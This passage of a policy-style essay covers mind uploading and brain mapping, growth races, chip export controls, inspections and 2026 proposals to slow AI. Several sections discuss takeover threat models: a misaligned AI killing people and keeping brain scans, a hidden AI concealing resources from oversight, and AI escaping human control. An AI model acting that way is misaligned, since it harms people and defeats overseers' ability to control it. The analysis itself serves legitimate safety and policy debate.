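Another method preserves a whole brain's structure but rules out reviving it. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy pumped a chemical fixative through the brains of rabbits and pigs before cooling them to −135°C. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed the connections between neurons intact, and the work won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2016 and 2018. But the fixative locks proteins in place and kills every cell, so this kind of preservation is useful only if someone can one day read the brain and upload it.

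A group could begin storing volunteers now, long before revival is possible. If it built ten vaults and each had a 30% chance of surviving an attack, there would be a 97% chance that at least one survived. That assumes the vaults fail independently, which is optimistic against an AI that has killed everyone else and has years to search. Somebody or something would also have to keep the vaults cold.

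The stored people would depend completely on the AI that looked after them. Christiano thought it might be wise to make AI always accept correction, but people in storage couldn't correct it. Unless the law changed, they could also lose their property as soon as they went into storage, and with it any influence over the future they had hoped to protect. Cryonics companies, which freeze people in the hope of reviving them, normally begin only after legal death, when a person's belongings pass to heirs.

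### Mapping a brain

Uploading would make death by disease impossible, because there would be no living body to infect. In 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for how it might work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what has happened since. Scientists would record a person's brain activity during life, map the brain's structure after death and use both to build a working model. They would then have to test whether the model matched the original.

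To make the map, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which.

This works for a fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of every neuron in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which allowed the first connection-by-connection comparison of male and female brains. The mapping of larger brains is far behind. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last row is the number of neurons multiplied by their estimate of roughly $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish.

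| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 450 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data at 10-nanometer resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Largest volume imaged in this detail | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³ | 1 mm³ |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

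The price of mapping a brain's connections will probably keep falling. The first worm connectome, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a program to map a whole mouse brain to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, or roughly $1.40 to $14 per neuron. At those rates, one human brain would still cost between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.

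Time and labor are just as daunting. One American project plans to use two electron microscopes for five years to image up to 10 mm³ of mouse brain. At that pace, imaging a human brain in five years would take 240,000 microscopes. Reviewers of the human sample spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, which would come to about 150 million years of full-time work for a whole brain. AI has since cut some important errors by a factor of ten or more, and better AI could remove most of the remaining human work, but the tissue would still need to be cut and photographed.

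Fixed tissue keeps, so a brain stored this year could be mapped decades from now, when microscopes may be cheaper. But recording neurons' activity requires a living brain. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time. In mice, the most recorded so far is about 1 million neurons out of 70 million, and microscopes can't see the deeper ones because brain tissue scatters too much light. A probe in a human patient can pick up about 100 neurons. Anyone uploading a person would therefore have to work out how nearly all the neurons behaved from what they looked like after death.

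### Turning a map into a mind

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the diagram shows how many connections there are between two neurons, but not exactly how strong they are, how long a signal takes to arrive or what electrical properties the cells have. Modelers have to guess these values or fit them to other data.

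In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain in which every neuron had the same electrical properties and a single number scaled the strength of every connection. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is evidence that the brain's structure contains a lot of information about behavior. But Mineault points out that wiring varies little from fly to fly and drives much of what a fly does, while learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. The differences between people are probably in the details that this model leaves out.

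Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to eight large AI processors could supply. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 processors, which would easily fit in a modern data center. A Japanese supercomputer has already run a model with 68 billion neurons, as many as in the human cerebellum, though it took nearly ten minutes to simulate one second. The modelers connected those neurons by statistical rules rather than copying the wiring of any person's brain.

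Telling whether an upload had worked would be harder than running one. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned its antennae and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a handful of neurons in the simulated brain determined when the fly turned, walked or groomed, while separate software trained to imitate real flies moved its legs. The fly's vision was simulated but had little effect on its behavior.

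In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, so lifelike behavior can come from the translating network even when the brain belongs to a different animal.

The same mistake with a person could be fatal. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might fool the writer's friends but would probably make up an answer if they asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Since mapping destroys the brain, a clinic that relied on friends' judgments could kill its patients and replace them with convincing imitations. Proper tests would compare the upload's neural activity with the original's and check how both responded to disturbances,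 but almost none of the recordings needed for this exist for humans.

M2now's *Flies In The Machine* reports that Eon's next target is a mouse brain, and that Eon's fly model cannot form long-term memories because the connections in it never change. An upload with that limitation might remember its old life but would never get to know a new friend. It also could not reflect on what it wanted and change its mind, so an aligned AI would be serving a person who always stayed as they were on the day of the scan.

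Nobody has uploaded even a fly, as Mineault notes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. More money and AI researchers could speed this up enormously. Buterin notes that uploading arrives by 2029 in *AI 2027*, the scenario he was answering. Even at that pace, uploading would probably arrive later than the attacks it is meant to defeat, because an attacker would need only one working pathogen, while the defenders would need a reliable way to copy human minds and enough machines to run them.

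### Whether an upload would be safer

If uploading worked, it would remove more biological danger than any other remedy. Buterin suggests replacing the body with a humanoid robot and continuously sending backups to a different make of robot on Mars. He acknowledges that this might be the only measure that would keep an all-out biological war waged by AI from being extremely dangerous. It would even protect against mirror life, which could ruin crops and forests but wouldn't affect an uploaded person, who doesn't need food.

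A human mind might need thousands of processors, which would not fit in a robot today, so it would more likely run in a data center and control the robot remotely. Losing the robot would then be a minor expense, but the person would live in the data center, and Hendrycks and his coauthors expect governments to threaten data centers with cyberattacks and missiles. Uploaded people would also need electricity and chips as much as a paperclip-making AI would.

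Backups protect against destruction but make theft more likely. Suppose each place that stores a copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a separate 1% chance of a break-in. With five independent copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is one in 10 billion, but the chance that somebody steals at least one rises to 4.9%. Encryption would protect stored copies, but not a mind running on a machine the attacker controlled. The copies also might not be independent, since one software flaw could expose them all. Buterin's choice of a different brand for the backup is a sensible precaution against that.

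Someone who steals a copy of an uploaded mind can do things to it that a kidnapper can't do to a person. The thief could run it without its consent, alter its memories or make it work, and could repeat the same interrogation from the same starting point until one version gave up its passwords. The thief could also threaten to torture a thousand copies unless the original paid. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI scans its victims' brains after killing them and keeps copies for study or revival. Uploading could save people from death but leave them under an attacker's control indefinitely, and some people would reasonably prefer to die.

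Uploading could also make other people less safe. A government has to fear that a contagious weapon will spread back to its own people, but an uploaded group would not. Uploading would put people with aligned AI on more equal terms with a paperclip-maker, since neither side could infect the other, but it would also let a small uploaded group threaten everyone who still had a body.

### Consent, identity and changing values

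Adults can agree to an immune treatment and usually stop taking it if they regret it. An engineered child never agreed to the change, and neither did any descendants who inherit it. Uploading by any current mapping method would destroy the brain, so although the upload might regret the decision, switching it off would not bring the patient back. People who chose uploading because a plague was spreading would also be choosing under threat, which makes their consent less free even if their fear was justified.

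Philosophers disagree about whether the patient would survive uploading. Suppose a future scanner left the brain unharmed, and the upload woke up in a computer while the original went home and died of the plague a week later. The original would not have escaped death, even though somebody with the same memories was safe. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scanner had destroyed the brain.

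Derek Parfit, a philosopher who wrote about similar cases, held that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and intentions, and that being strictly the same person matters much less than people think. On his view, an accurate upload would give a dying person most of what they had reason to want. Someone who believes that a person is a living animal would say that the person had died and the upload was a replica. More physical evidence cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides could agree about every physical fact. An aligned AI would not have to settle it, but it would need to find out before an emergency what each person thought, and let those who rejected uploading refuse it even if they were about to die.

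Changed people may also want different things. An upload's values could shift because the scan was slightly wrong, because life without hunger or illness feels different, or because the upload edited itself. Self-editing is the most worrying because each edit can affect which edit the person chooses next. Someone who decides to care less about old friends will choose the next edit with that new indifference. Christiano also fears that genetic engineering could shift people's values, though over generations rather than in an afternoon.

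Copying would change a population's values even if no individual changed. If one upload doubled its number of copies every year and another made none, there would be 1,024 of the first and one of the second after ten years. Over time, most of the population would hold the values of those who most wanted to multiply. In a talk about the world after aligned AI, Joe Carlsmith argued that good values, such as love of beauty or the wish to prevent suffering, may be unable to compete with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Limits on copying could slow this down, but making people less fragile was supposed to avoid restrictions of that kind.

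The law would have to decide who uploaded people were. If a woman's two copies disagreed, it would be unclear which one her AI should obey and which one owned her company. If every copy could vote, one person could win an election by making enough copies. Copies would still need some rights, or a hosting company could delete someone for missing a payment.

### Pressure on people who refuse

The case for pressing people to accept a change is strongest when refusal endangers others. Many governments already require vaccines for schoolchildren for this reason, and a safe immune treatment that stopped infections from spreading could justify a similar requirement. For a disease with a reproduction number of 15, about 7% of people could refuse a perfect treatment without causing sustained spread. Refusing to be uploaded is different because someone who keeps a vulnerable body mostly endangers themselves.

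Pressure to upload could still arise without any law. The first people to upload would be those who could pay for it, perhaps billions of dollars each. Once they were safe from disease, they would have less reason to pay for everyone else's masks, clean air and monitoring. If they also held most political power, those protections might decay, and people who wanted to keep their bodies could no longer do so safely. A government could prevent this by guaranteeing the protections for as long as anyone wanted them. This would cost little compared with uploading, since respirators for 330 million people cost about $3.3 billion.

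A stronger immune system protects what people wanted to protect, because they go on living much as they did before. Uploading protects it only for people who would regard the upload as themselves and whose values would survive the move. For anyone else, uploading would itself cause part of the harm an attacker intends. It would also be an odd use of flexible influence, the power to decide later, because people would irreversibly choose what to become before working out what they wanted. Keeping a backup while still living in the body would avoid that choice, but no existing method can map a brain's connections without destroying the brain.

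## Keeping up with those who refuse the limits

Masks, monitoring and limits on AI all take resources, and anyone who does without them can invest those resources in growth instead. A person or an AI that doesn't care about human safety might therefore grow from a small minority into a power too strong for the majority to restrain. How long the majority can defend itself and enforce its rules depends on the size of its lead and how fast the others are catching up.

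### How long a lead lasts

Christiano raises a version of this problem about spending. Suppose an AI owns 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in long-run influence, while people own the other 99%, invest a tenth of it the same way, and spend the rest on living well. The AI then invests 1 unit for every 9.9 that people invest, so its share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 9%.

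Christiano replied that the AI gains this advantage only once, because whatever people set aside can then grow as fast as the AI's investments, and that a majority could take some of the advantage back by taxing it. Wei Dai was not reassured, because people might on reflection wish they had saved much more, and then even a single loss could take away much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that people may neglect the long term. He was particularly worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

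A difference in growth rates is more dangerous because it compounds, as it did for the hedge fund. If the minority's yearly growth factor is *g* times the majority's, a minority that starts with 1% catches up after ln 99 ÷ ln *g* years.

| Minority's yearly growth factor, compared with the majority's | Years to draw level from 1% | Years if the spending advantage comes first | Share a tax must take each year to cancel the gap |
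|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 48 | 24 | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 times | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The spending advantage halves the time in every row. If the minority also grows faster, a single loss therefore matters more than Christiano's first reply suggests. Taxation looks feasible in the first row, but in the last it amounts to confiscation, and the majority would have to know what the minority owned, which a hidden AI would not report.

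These gaps probably wouldn't last for decades. A company that grows by selling things needs customers, and the majority can refuse to trade with it. But owners inside the majority may prefer to invest with whoever is growing fastest. If they moved 2% of the majority's wealth to the minority each year, the minority would own half of all wealth in about 34 years, even if both groups grew at the same rate.

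Individual DNA suppliers may lose orders, but most limits on dangerous biology would barely affect a country's growth. DNA screening might cost Britain £60 million a year, which is 0.002% of its roughly £3 trillion economy. Even if such rules made the majority grow 0.1% a year more slowly than everyone else, a group that refused them and started with 1% of the world economy would need about 4,600 years to catch up.

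Limits on AI development put a developer at a much greater disadvantage, because whoever has the best AI can use it to build the next one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the developer stops, the rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, the rival takes a year, and at four-fifths speed, two and a half years. A rival that learns by copying the leader would take longer, and one whose own research was accelerating would take less time. A majority that restrains only itself gradually loses its lead, so to keep the limits for longer, it has to slow the others down too.

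### Controlling chips

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to control, since few companies can make them and large projects need thousands. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his coauthors compare them to uranium, which governments restricted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They suggest monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building chips that report their location. These measures are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, a goal every great power has a reason to share.

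The United States aims its own controls mainly at China. It already restricted shipments of advanced chips there, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. A new rule tries to close this gap, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls.

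*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance," or about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading customers over linked sites, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

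The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that halved Moonshot's rate of progress, an American developer could also slow to half speed and keep its lead.

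But the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and they become less useful if better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. The controls may also make cooperation harder. China shares America's interest in keeping a doomsday cult from using AI to make a plague, but it has no reason to help enforce controls on its own companies.

### What inspectors can find

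Two rivals could agree to slow down together if each could check what the other was doing. Without checks, they would have to rely on trust or on threats of sabotage. Arms control offers some evidence about how well inspections work.

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. They found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider access, and within months they uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work was done at a research center the agency had been visiting. The earlier inspectors could count what Iraq showed them but had little power to look for anything else. The agency has since adopted a stronger agreement that lets it visit more places and test for traces of nuclear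 material, though only in countries that accept it.

Biological weapons were harder still. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons program. After a defector described the program, American and British experts visited several of its laboratories in 1991. They saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Much of the equipment for growing a weapon can also make vaccines, so the visits could not show whether the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program the following year.

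A large AI data center is hard to hide, which makes it more like a uranium enrichment plant than a biological laboratory. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would have more trouble telling what the chips were used for, since a company can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same machines.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for each leading AI company to host outside evaluators with roughly the access an employee has, much as some banks host government supervisors. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could probably catch a company that quietly broke its promises, but a government running a secret military project would not let them in. Amodei accepts that checking whether authoritarian governments comply would be a serious challenge.

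In a conditional agreement, governments, including at least those of the United States and China, could promise to halt risky training only if AI came too close to escaping human control. This should be easier to sign, because nobody gives up anything until then. But someone would have to decide that AI had come that close, and by then stopping would mean giving up the most. A country that expected to win the race would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence. Public institutes from several countries could make the judgment if their inspectors were already at work before it was needed.

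### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

Many people at the leading AI companies now want a way to slow down together. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down jointly. Fortune reported that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wants the government, not any one company, to control the tools and decide whether to use them.

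Amodei went further in September, arguing that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

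The wait would gain less time than he hoped in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the group's own modeling. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates depend on the same model, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

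Four months would cover the defensive lag for masks already in storage, but not for clean air. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

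Amodei expects the existing lead to be enough for reasonable precautions. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills that would help hold China back. A lead of several months allows a delay of about four months, but not Lifland's delay of many years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If people already had aligned AI, they would need the extra time only to build defenses, and the shorter delay would look more useful.

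Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days if companies kept it up throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland's modeling suggests this delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

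On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

### Whether the leading companies would gain

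David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed cost of complying, but that this would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks had objected more specifically in October that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would reach beyond big tech. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. He has a point, because training a model at that threshold costs about $14 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, and a well-funded startup can already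 afford that. Raising the threshold as AI improved would spare such companies, but it would also exempt models that had been at the frontier a few years earlier, which a cultist could still find useful.

The waiting period helps incumbents less than the audits do. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so the leader has to wait and companies further behind do not. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that obey the federal law to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company looking mainly for protection would probably ask for the opposite.

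Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei could be sincere and still write rules that suit Anthropic. Officials who don't depend on the leading companies should therefore set the thresholds, after hearing from small developers and people exposed to the risks.

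### What governments have promised

The chip rule is binding, but most other recent steps are not. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. In December, VandeHei and Allen reported that no new laws or real enforcement had followed Amodei's first essay.

The United States and China have taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. In November, Trump spoke of an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military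 SI* (2026).

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal commits nobody, though such a framework would give more countries a say than a deal between two of them.

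### Who is bound without a say

The United States and China could restrain most of the leading AI companies by themselves, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. A coalition with 99% of the world's computing power might also represent a minority of the world's people. Everyone else would have to live with the coalition's limits, and with the danger if those limits were too weak.

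The November chip rule shows how this can happen. It took effect the day the government published it, and the public has 60 days afterward to comment. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company may therefore need permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without a license. The risk of diversion may be real, but exempting American companies makes the rule look like trade policy and gives other governments less reason to help enforce it.

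The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a better offer to the countries it restricted. Most members agreed not to have nuclear weapons, and in return they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined, though many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the agreement. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee its members access to powerful AI running in data centers elsewhere and a fair share of vaccines and protective equipment.

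Nobody needs a cult's consent to stop it from releasing a plague. But a country or company that has done nothing wrong should get a hearing before a limit takes effect, see as much of the evidence as is safe to share, and be able to appeal to someone who does not profit from the limit. The limit should also expire unless the parties renew it. In an emergency, a limit could take effect at once, but it would lapse after 90 days if the people it bound had not had a hearing.
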